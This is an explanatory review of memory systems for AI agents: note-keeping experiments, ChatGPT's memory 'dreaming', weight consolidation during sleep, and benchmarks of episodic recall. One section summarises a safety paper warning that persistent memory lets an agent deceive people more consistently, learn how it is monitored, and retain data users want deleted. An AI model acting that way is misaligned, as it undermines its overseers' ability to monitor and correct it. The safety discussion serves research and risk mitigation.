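### What Anthropic's experiments found

Anthropic also used Pokémon Red to compare what different models saved. Over 10,000 steps, the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 recorded battles, items and characters indiscriminately. It ended up with 413 files, spent much of its effort searching them, and won one of the game's badges. Claude Fable 5 kept nine files (Lorica gives ten) of plans, strategies and rules that it had tested, and won four badges. Claude Opus 5.5, which kept its notes short and up to date, finished the game.

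The models also differ in almost every other ability, so their results don't show that fewer notes lead to better play. Fable 5 would probably have beaten Sonnet 3.7 if neither had kept notes. Measuring how much the notes contributed would require giving the same model both sets, or comparing it with a copy whose memory is wiped between tasks, as Lorica recommends.

The company's test of instructions is more informative about what to save. Claude benefited more from its memory when it judged what was important than when it followed fixed rules. An instruction to record only failures reduced the benefit. This agrees with ReasoningBank, where most of the improvement came from lessons about successes.

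In another test, models answered questions about databases and could learn from their mistakes. According to 杨, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote down guesses without checking them. Such guesses can lead to the self-reinforcing errors described earlier. Claude Opus 5 was the first model to check its rules before saving them, and it also recorded earlier answers and warnings about traps.

The wiki-like pages helped with some questions about company documents. *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 met 61 per cent of the marking criteria with both the wiki and a search tool, and 53 per cent with search alone. The test had only 25 questions. The wiki made no clear difference in a task where finding a single document was usually enough. Building and maintaining it also takes extra computation.

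Anthropic sells this feature and chose which tests to publish. However, theahura (2026), an independent developer whose company had built a product around saved sessions, reports in *Agentics* that searching past sessions brought no benefit on software tasks when agents had other sources of context. Automatically extracting lessons from the sessions did not help much either, unless a person was involved. Software may be a special case, because the code already records most of what earlier sessions achieved.

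### Dreaming in ChatGPT

OpenAI also uses the word "dreaming", for a process that maintains ChatGPT's memory of each user. When ChatGPT's memory launched in April 2024, it was a list of facts saved during conversations, often at the user's request. These facts went out of date. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process that reads past conversations and updates the memory without being asked, and in June 2026 it made a new version of this process the basis of the whole memory system.

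OpenAI's *Dreaming* gives the example of a user who mentions a trip to Singapore in July. Once the trip is over, the system changes the note to say that the user went there in July 2026, so ChatGPT stops recommending restaurants in Singapore. A list of saved sentences would not update by itself when the date passed. Users can read a summary of what the system has stored and correct it.

The company reports that, in its own tests, the new version was better at recalling relevant facts, following users' preferences and keeping up with the passage of time. Offering the feature to free users also takes about a fifth of the computation it did before.

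### Ten nights of rewriting

Zou ran an independent test of a similar process. The agent, based on Claude Opus 5.5, went through ten simulated days of conversation, each about 130,000 tokens long. Every night it read that day's transcript and its existing notes, then added, updated or merged notes. By the end, the notes were limited to 117,000 tokens, about a tenth of everything the agent had read.

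After the tenth night, the agent correctly answered 76 per cent of the questions about what users had told it. An agent that used the same space for the most recent parts of the transcripts correctly answered 14 per cent. The rewritten notes also helped with new tasks. For example, one user never had more than about 15 minutes at a time but did not say so as an instruction. An agent that had noticed this would split a long job into short parts. The agent with rewritten notes acted on 53 per cent of such facts in tasks unlike the conversations where they had come up, compared with 8 per cent for the agent with recent transcripts.

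The main purpose of the experiment was to test the neuroscientist Erik Hoel's theory that dreams are strange because distortion stops the brain from learning each day's events too literally. Engineers add noise to a neural network's training data for a similar reason. To mimic this distortion, Zou altered up to 40 per cent of each day's messages before the agent rewrote its notes. This never improved the agent's performance on new tasks, but the test used only 12 facts in each of three sets of conversations, so it could have missed a small benefit.

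Recall depended heavily on the type of distortion. When Zou mixed in passages from *Moby-Dick*, the agent recognised that they did not belong, left them out, and remembered as much as before. When he replaced details with plausible false ones, recall fell from 76 to 60 per cent. On questions whose answer appeared in several messages, at least one of which was still correct, the agent got only 40 per cent right, compared with 75 per cent without distortion. Like the students who remembered broken glass, it had accepted a false detail that fitted the rest of the story.

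### Do the results conflict?

Zhang and colleagues report serious damage when their agents rewrite their own notes, while another team reports an improvement when Claude does the same. The most likely explanation is that the models have different evidence available when they rewrite. In the streaming test, the model saw the solution to one puzzle and its existing lessons about the other 18, so it could change a lesson about a puzzle whose solution it could not see. A model that goes back to its logs can check an old note against what happened, as Claude did with the misplaced building.

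The results on the 19 puzzles directly support this. The model, the puzzles and the correct solutions were the same in both conditions, and the lessons did no harm when the model could see every solution while writing them. Bartlett's participants who had only the previous person's version were in the same position as the streaming agent. They could not restore the canoes because that version did not mention them.

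However, access to the evidence cannot be the whole explanation. Zou's agent did not reread earlier days, so from the second night onwards it too was updating old notes without their sources. Yet it remembered facts from the first days about as well as those from the last. It made only ten updates, compared with hundreds in some of the puzzle experiments. It also mostly had to preserve facts, which a model can copy from one version to the next. A lesson about a type of puzzle has to cover cases the model has not seen, so each revision can more easily make it too broad or too narrow.

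Whether an agent should keep original records or rewrite them also depends on how much fits in its context. Original records did best in Zhang and colleagues' tests, where they fitted. In Zou's test the records did not fit, and keeping only the latest records was far worse than rewriting. An agent could instead keep all its records outside the context and search them, but Zou did not test this.

Rereading the logs also has limits. A log can contain false statements, and Zou's results suggest that a model will treat them as true if they are plausible. The model's old notes are present while it rereads, and they may bias its interpretation, as they did in the puzzle experiments. As the logs grow, the model will eventually have to select which ones to reread. Anthropic's results are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues, but no one has yet used the same tasks to compare dreaming with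 simply keeping the records.

### Consolidating into the weights

All these agents store their lessons as text. A model can also learn from recent experience by changing its weights, which is closer to what the cortex does but risks catastrophic forgetting. Nothing in the context of today's language models passes into their weights, so Behrouz and colleagues compare them to people with amnesia who keep their old knowledge but cannot form new memories.

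Their solution, which Google Research's *The sleep framework* presented in October 2026, is a network whose parts learn at different speeds. Fast parts change often and hold recent information, while slow parts change rarely. Before a fast part overwrites what it holds, the model stops taking in new data and "sleeps":

1. It calculates the coming change to the fast part but does not apply it yet.
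2. It adds a small set of new weights to the next slower part and freezes all the others.
3. It trains the new weights until the changed model responds as the unchanged one did. The unchanged model acts as the teacher and the changed one as the student.
4. It applies the change and clears the extra weights that the fast part had gained in earlier sleeps.

Because only the new weights change in the third step, the training cannot overwrite older knowledge. The student learns partly by continuing texts that the teacher has written. It receives a reward of

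w × (same meaning) + (1 − w) × (similarity of wording)

where w is between 0 and 1. The first term is 1 if the two continuations mean the same and 0 if they do not. The second is the share of the text that the student would not have to edit to match the teacher's, or 0 if the two differ too much. Suppose w is 0.5, and the student's 20-token continuation has the right meaning but needs 5 edits. The reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875.

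In a second phase, also called dreaming but very different from Anthropic's procedure, the model writes its own training texts and deliberately brings in unrelated parts of its knowledge to look for new connections. It then trains a separate copy of itself on each selected text. If a copy improves at the task, the model is rewarded for writing that text, so it gradually learns to write more useful ones.

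The researchers tested the first phase alone on models with 3 and 8 billion parameters that had to learn new categories of text one after another. On all three datasets, it was more accurate than the alternatives, including a well-known method that protects important weights from change. IT之家's *告别知识截止日* (2026) reports that the full method could handle contexts of about 10 million tokens and lost almost nothing when it learned several unfamiliar languages in stages. The models are small by current standards, and the paper describes parts of the method as a proof of concept.

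### Who may change an agent's memories

Memories that persist between tasks also raise safety concerns. In a 2025 paper, *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied and mitigated*, the computer scientist Chad DeChant argued that developers should address these concerns before such memory becomes widespread. An agent that remembers what it has done and said can deceive people more consistently. It may learn more about its own situation, including how people monitor it. It can keep information that its users want it to forget. Its behaviour also becomes harder to predict from earlier tests because its memories keep changing.

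DeChant also sees benefits, because a reliable record of what an agent did would help people understand its actions and notice when something has gone wrong. He proposes four principles to secure these benefits. People should be able to understand the memories, and to add or delete them. Developers should store the memories separately from the rest of the system so that they can be removed. The agent should not be able to edit them.

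Dreaming can follow the last of these principles, even though its purpose is to let the agent edit its notes, as long as the agent cannot change its logs. A person or the agent can then check any note against the record of what happened. Zhang and colleagues recommend much the same arrangement, though their reason is that agents perform better when they keep the evidence behind their lessons.

Knowledge in a network's weights is harder to reconcile with DeChant's principles. A user can correct a false statement in ChatGPT's summary, but no one can read from the weights what a network learned during a particular round of sleep. After several rounds, what came from one conversation may also have mixed with the model's other knowledge, which would make it very difficult to remove.

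## Whether language models remember events as people do

A language agent with saved logs and notes can answer questions about what it did last week, and developers often call this episodic memory. Some researchers think a system needs more than a store of past experiences to have episodic memory, but they disagree about what else it needs. Most tests of such memories measure only how well a system answers questions about events described in a text.

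### Five properties

Pink, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, define episodic memory for language agents by five properties:

- long-term storage, so that the agent can retrieve a memory however much text it has processed since;
- explicit reasoning, so that it can answer questions about the memory and use it to work things out;
- learning from a single exposure;
- details of one particular occasion;
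- the context of the event, such as when, where and why it happened.

They then checked existing methods against the list.

| Property | Context window | Document search | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term storage | No | Yes | Yes |
| Explicit reasoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Single exposure | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Particular occasion | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Context of the event | Yes | No | No |

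Pink and colleagues compare human memory and language models on five properties. They rate working memory, which holds what a person has in mind at the moment, the same as the context window, and semantic memory the same as the fine-tuned model. None of the methods they checked clearly has all five properties.

The marks describe each method as developers usually apply it. Document search fails on context because programs usually cut a text into passages and store each one with little record of where it came from. Adding a date and a place to each passage is easy, and the characters in Smallville already had timestamps on their memories. The limit of the context window is harder to remove. Pink and colleagues are thinking of projects like Linux, with decades of history and over 40 million lines of code, and they want the computation needed for each new token to stay constant as the history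 grows. They propose combining the methods. The agent would move events from its context to an outside store, bring them back when needed, and gradually train its weights on them.

Much of what reinforcement-learning researchers call episodic memory would not meet this definition. The table of best returns, for example, keeps the highest return for each action in a state but no record of the occasion. In *A Proposal for Intelligent Agents with Episodic Memory*, Murphy, Vacaro and colleagues (2020) objected that the term often means saving a network's internal state. The agent can load an old state and continue from there, but no one can recover what happened from that state. The agent that recognised returning tasks by their barcodes saves states in this way. The Reconstructive Memory Agent is a partial exception, because it learned to rebuild the image, action and reward from what it stored.

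Murphy and colleagues wanted to build an agent that could revisit its past, but they had built only some of the parts. The agent would record each change in its estimate of its surroundings, so that it could rebuild an old scene and step forwards or backwards in time from there. A person could then ask it to show where it had been.

### Reliving, function and mechanism

Tulving came to regard the feeling of reliving an event as essential to episodic memory, but none of the five properties involves it. An agent with all five might therefore still only know about its past, rather than remember it in his sense. *Synthesizing the temporal self* notes that this subjective experience remains relatively neglected even in research on people. Recall tests cannot detect it in a machine, because a system could give the same answers with or without it.

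The alternative is to judge by function, meaning what the memory does for its owner. This makes the question testable, but it may count too many things as episodic memory. Someone with severe amnesia who keeps a detailed diary can look up where she was last Tuesday and whom she met. The diary serves some of the functions of episodic memory, but she is still amnesic. Boyle and Brown similarly argue that different traits may serve the same function in different species, so finding the food it hid does not prove that an animal has episodic memory. Failing to find the food is also weak evidence that the animal lacks it, since episodic memory may have several functions and serve only some of them in a given species.

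A stricter test is based on how the memory works. According to *Eliminating episodic memory?*, each memory system in Tulving's theory has its own principles of operation, kind of representation and basis in the brain. A folder of text notes clearly fails the last requirement, and searching it for similar wording is probably not much like human recall.

Boyle and Blomkvist (2024), in *Elements of Episodic Memory*, suggest calling what these machines have "event memory". Some researchers already use this term for explicit memories that combine several details of a past event but may lack the sense of reliving it. Psychologists cautiously write of "episodic-like" memory in scrub jays, while AI researchers freely write of "episodic memory" in machines, so the evidence can seem stronger for machines than for birds. Boyle and Blomkvist think the choice of term matters because episodic memory plays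 a role in how people think about ethics.

Whether an agent's memory is called episodic matters little to a developer who wants the agent to finish its tasks. It matters more to anyone who hopes to learn about human memory from a machine, because that requires some similarity in how the two work.

### What artificial agents can teach about memory

Boyle and Blomkvist distinguish two uses of artificial agents in the study of memory. The first is to help explain how human memory actually works, which requires the agent's memory to resemble human memory in the relevant respects. Researchers have seldom checked whether it does. The second is to show that an explanation is possible, and so worth testing in people or animals. An agent can do this even if the resemblance is doubtful.

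Boyle and Blomkvist's most interesting example is Temporal Value Transport, the algorithm that learned to fetch a key for a door it would reach much later. Tulving proposed a similar "spoon test" for animals and children, in which the subject must pick up a tool to use later somewhere else. Many psychologists think episodic memory helps with such planning by letting people imagine the future. Temporal Value Transport recalls the past but doesn't simulate the future, so Boyle and Blomkvist conclude that something like episodic memory could support planning without imagination.

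That is a fair conclusion about what is possible, but the agent needed a great many runs to learn to take the key, whereas a traveller can pack an adaptor for her first trip abroad without any such practice. The agent therefore shows how memory could build a useful habit, but is less informative about planning for something new.

Artificial agents are also relevant to a dispute about why episodic memory evolved. Some philosophers have proposed that it is a by-product of the ability to imagine the future and has no use of its own. Boyle and Blomkvist reply that agents using the table of best returns learned quickly in mazes where rewards were rare, so remembering past events could be useful for that reason alone.

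Researchers can also remove one part of an artificial agent while leaving the rest unchanged, which they cannot do with a brain. In a tank-fighting game, an agent with a memory for events, built on the SOAR architecture, learned to dodge missiles and move out of its enemies' sight. A comparison agent without such a memory did not do so reliably. Boyle and Blomkvist want more experiments of this kind, because two different algorithms usually differ in many ways besides memory.

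### A book of invented events

*Episodic Memories Generation and Evaluation Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Huet, Ben Houidi and Rossi, 2025) presents the best-known test of whether language models can recall events by time and place. Each event consists of a date, a place, a main character and something that happens. A program draws these from lists of 100 each, favouring some items so that certain characters and places recur. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then writes a chapter about each event, and automatic checks confirm that the chapter contains the right details. Because the events are invented, a model cannot know the answers from its training.

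The short book has 20 chapters and about 10,000 tokens. The long one has 200 chapters and about 103,000 tokens, with 196 usable events and 686 questions. Each question gives some details of an event and asks for others. It might ask for everyone who did something on a certain date, or for every date on which a character was at a particular place. Some questions ask for a character's latest known location or for a chronological list. Others are about events that never happened, so the right answer is that there were none.

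The main score, F1, penalises both missing and invented items:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's items that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct items that the model gives. If a character visited four places and the model names three, two of them correctly, precision is 2/3, recall is 1/2, and F1 is 0.57. A second language model marks the answers, with some leniency.

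The table shows results for the long book, leaving out the questions about the latest state and the order of events.

| Model (average F1) | No matching event | One | Two | Three to five | Six or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, whole book in context | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, document search | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| o1-mini, whole book in context | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
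| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.19 |

The first two did best overall, with no significant difference between them. For the other two, a single column can be misleading. A model that always replied "none" would score 1 in the first column and 0 in the rest, and o1-mini came close to that. The fine-tuned model had trained on the questions with one matching event, so its 0.83 there measures how well it had memorised the answers. It invented something every time the right answer was "none", probably because it had never been trained to give that answer.

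Document search worked especially poorly with dates. When a question gave only a date and two events matched, the four models with search scored 0.2 or 0.3, while GPT-4o scored 0.7 with the whole book in context. The search retrieved single paragraphs, and a chapter's date might appear in only one paragraph, which did not necessarily include who was there or what they did.

The models had even more trouble keeping track of change. On questions about characters with at least two events, no model gave the latest state correctly more than 36 per cent of the time. When asked for a full chronological list, no model included every item in more than 18 per cent of cases, even when order was ignored.

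People also find it harder to recall an event when the cue fits many others, and Huet and colleagues see a parallel in the falling scores. But a person who has read the book once has to rely on memory, while a model with the book in its context still has the text. When the model misses an event, it has failed to find or use the relevant passage.

The book is also simpler than life in some ways. Its dates are explicit, whereas people say "last week" or "after the party". Its chapters are independent, so no event causes a later one.

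### Newer scores

Published results on this test lag well behind model releases. *Beyond Fact Retrieval* (Rajesh, Holur and colleagues, 2025) reports an overall F1 of 0.85 on the 200-chapter book and 0.773 on a 2,000-chapter version of over a million tokens. Its system reads the book in advance and keeps a running record of each character's role, condition, place and time.

This helps, for example, with a chapter in which an unnamed man enters the Metropolitan Museum of Art, hears a chime that reminds him of the date, and later attends a talk by Carter Stewart. The text never directly states where and when Stewart spoke. The system infers that people who take part in the same event share its place and time, and adds both to Stewart's record. When asked where and when Stewart had given such talks, a rival system missed one place and made up two. Another retrieved the right chapters along with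 many irrelevant ones, and the model then made up three places.

*CAST* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups neighbouring passages into scenes if they are close in at least two of time, place and topic, then lists the scenes in which each character appears. Across three short books and a set of long conversations, its F1 was on average 8.11 points higher than those of the other memory systems tested. The experiments used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model.

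These scores therefore do not show how well the best models of late 2026 would do. These models can find a single stated fact in far longer texts, so they would probably do well on questions about one event. It is less certain how they would do on questions that combine many events, because leading models still had trouble combining scattered information in the long-context tests described earlier.

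### Searching a graph of dated events

The question about Stewart's talks requires a system to connect people, places and dates, and similarity search alone does this badly. Shu, Jonnalagedda and colleagues (2026), in *REMem*, describe a memory organised around time. It works as follows:

1. A language model turns each conversation or passage into short summaries, called gists, and replaces expressions such as "yesterday" with dates.
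2. It also extracts facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object, and adds the time or period to which the fact applies. It keeps old facts even if later ones contradict them.
3. The program joins these in a graph. Each gist has links to the people and things it mentions, and to other gists with very similar meanings.
4. To answer a question, a language model searches by meaning or by exact words, limits the search to a period if necessary, and follows links to related events. It can search several times before it answers.

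In one example, the model had to say what kind of deal John got in December. The memory held a gist dated 19 December 2023 about a deal with an outdoor gear company, which gave the right answer. An ordinary search led the model to a deal with a drinks company instead.

Shu and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4.1-mini. Two of the benchmarks, LoCoMo and REALTALK, test recollection of long conversations, which are invented in LoCoMo and real in REALTALK. The other two test reasoning about time. HippoRAG 2, an earlier memory system, also uses a graph but does not model time.

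| Test (per cent correct) | Whole text in context | HippoRAG 2 | REMem, one search | REMem, repeated searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 76.7 | 74.0 | 77.5 | 76.2 |
| REALTALK | 65.1 | 55.8 | 65.3 | 63.7 |
| Complex-TR | 81.6 | 81.5 | 82.6 | 89.6 |
| Test of Time | 79.7 | 66.9 | 72.5 | 93.1 |

The paper's summary reports gains over other memory systems of 3.4 points on recollection and 13.4 on reasoning. The first figure matches REMem's F1 lead over HippoRAG 2 on LoCoMo. The second is its lead on Test of Time over the same language model given the whole text in context. REMem led HippoRAG 2 on that test by 26.2 points.

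On the conversation tests, REMem did about as well as a model given the full text, but it used much less text. Each LoCoMo question took 26,000 tokens with the full text, 9,000 with repeated searches and 900 with one search. Repeated searching made little difference on these questions because the evidence for most of them came from a single conversation, but it helped a great deal on the reasoning tests.

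Some of the gain in reasoning comes from prompting rather than better memory. On Complex-TR, adding a prompt that guides a model through reasoning about time raised ordinary search's score from 80.4 to 88.3 per cent, nearly closing the gap with REMem. The same prompt did not help ordinary search on Test of Time, where the graph and its search tools seem to have mattered more.

Accuracy on LoCoMo depended most on the gists. Removing them lowered it from 76.2 to 48.9 per cent, while removing the separate facts lowered it only to 74.1. This is consistent with the view that a memory of an event should keep its details together.

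Shu and colleagues also tested 446 LoCoMo questions that had no answer in the conversations. REMem recognised 57 per cent of them as unanswerable, compared with 8 per cent for Mem0, another memory system. A third system, Graphiti, recognised 84 per cent, but only because it refused to answer so often that most of its refusals were wrong. When REMem made mistakes on LoCoMo, it had often found the right part of the record but misread it. For instance, when asked for Nate's favourite video game, it named another game he liked.

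### Recall, action and the imagined future

Other tests use different material. *Testing Memory Capabilities in Large Language Models* found that models trained to follow instructions could put passages from a book in the right order when they had the text in context. *S-EMBER* (2026) uses long first-person video, like that from a wearable camera, and reports that systems still have trouble placing events precisely in time. AMA-Bench's *Leaderboard* covers questions about agents' own long runs, including what caused what and how the situation changed. Remembering these runs is closer to human episodic memory, which is mostly of things people did or saw themselves.

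A high score on any of these would not show that a system remembers as people do. People make characteristic memory errors, such as recalling the word "sleep" from a list that did not contain it. Boyle and Blomkvist suggest borrowing a method from animal research that compares detailed patterns of behaviour, including biases and limits, as well as success. A system that made no such errors would be a poor model of human memory, though it might be more useful.

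Recall tests also rarely measure whether remembering improves what an agent does next. On the simulated apps of AppWorld, giving an agent the most similar records from its past lowered its success rate, even though the search worked correctly. A benchmark made only of questions about a finished text cannot show whether a memory is useful. That requires running the same agent on new tasks with and without the memory, as some of the experiments on language agents did.

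These tests include almost nothing on imagining the future, even though it is half of mental time travel. Boyle and Blomkvist found too little evidence to say how memory for events relates to simulating the future in artificial agents. In the nearest case they describe, a humanoid robot called iCub had to build the tallest tower it could from blocks of different shapes. It had encountered each block with only one other shape before, so no single memory contained the solution. The robot combined pieces of several past episodes into a plan for a tower it had never built. Psychologists give people a similar task when they ask someone to imagine a person from one memory in a place from another.
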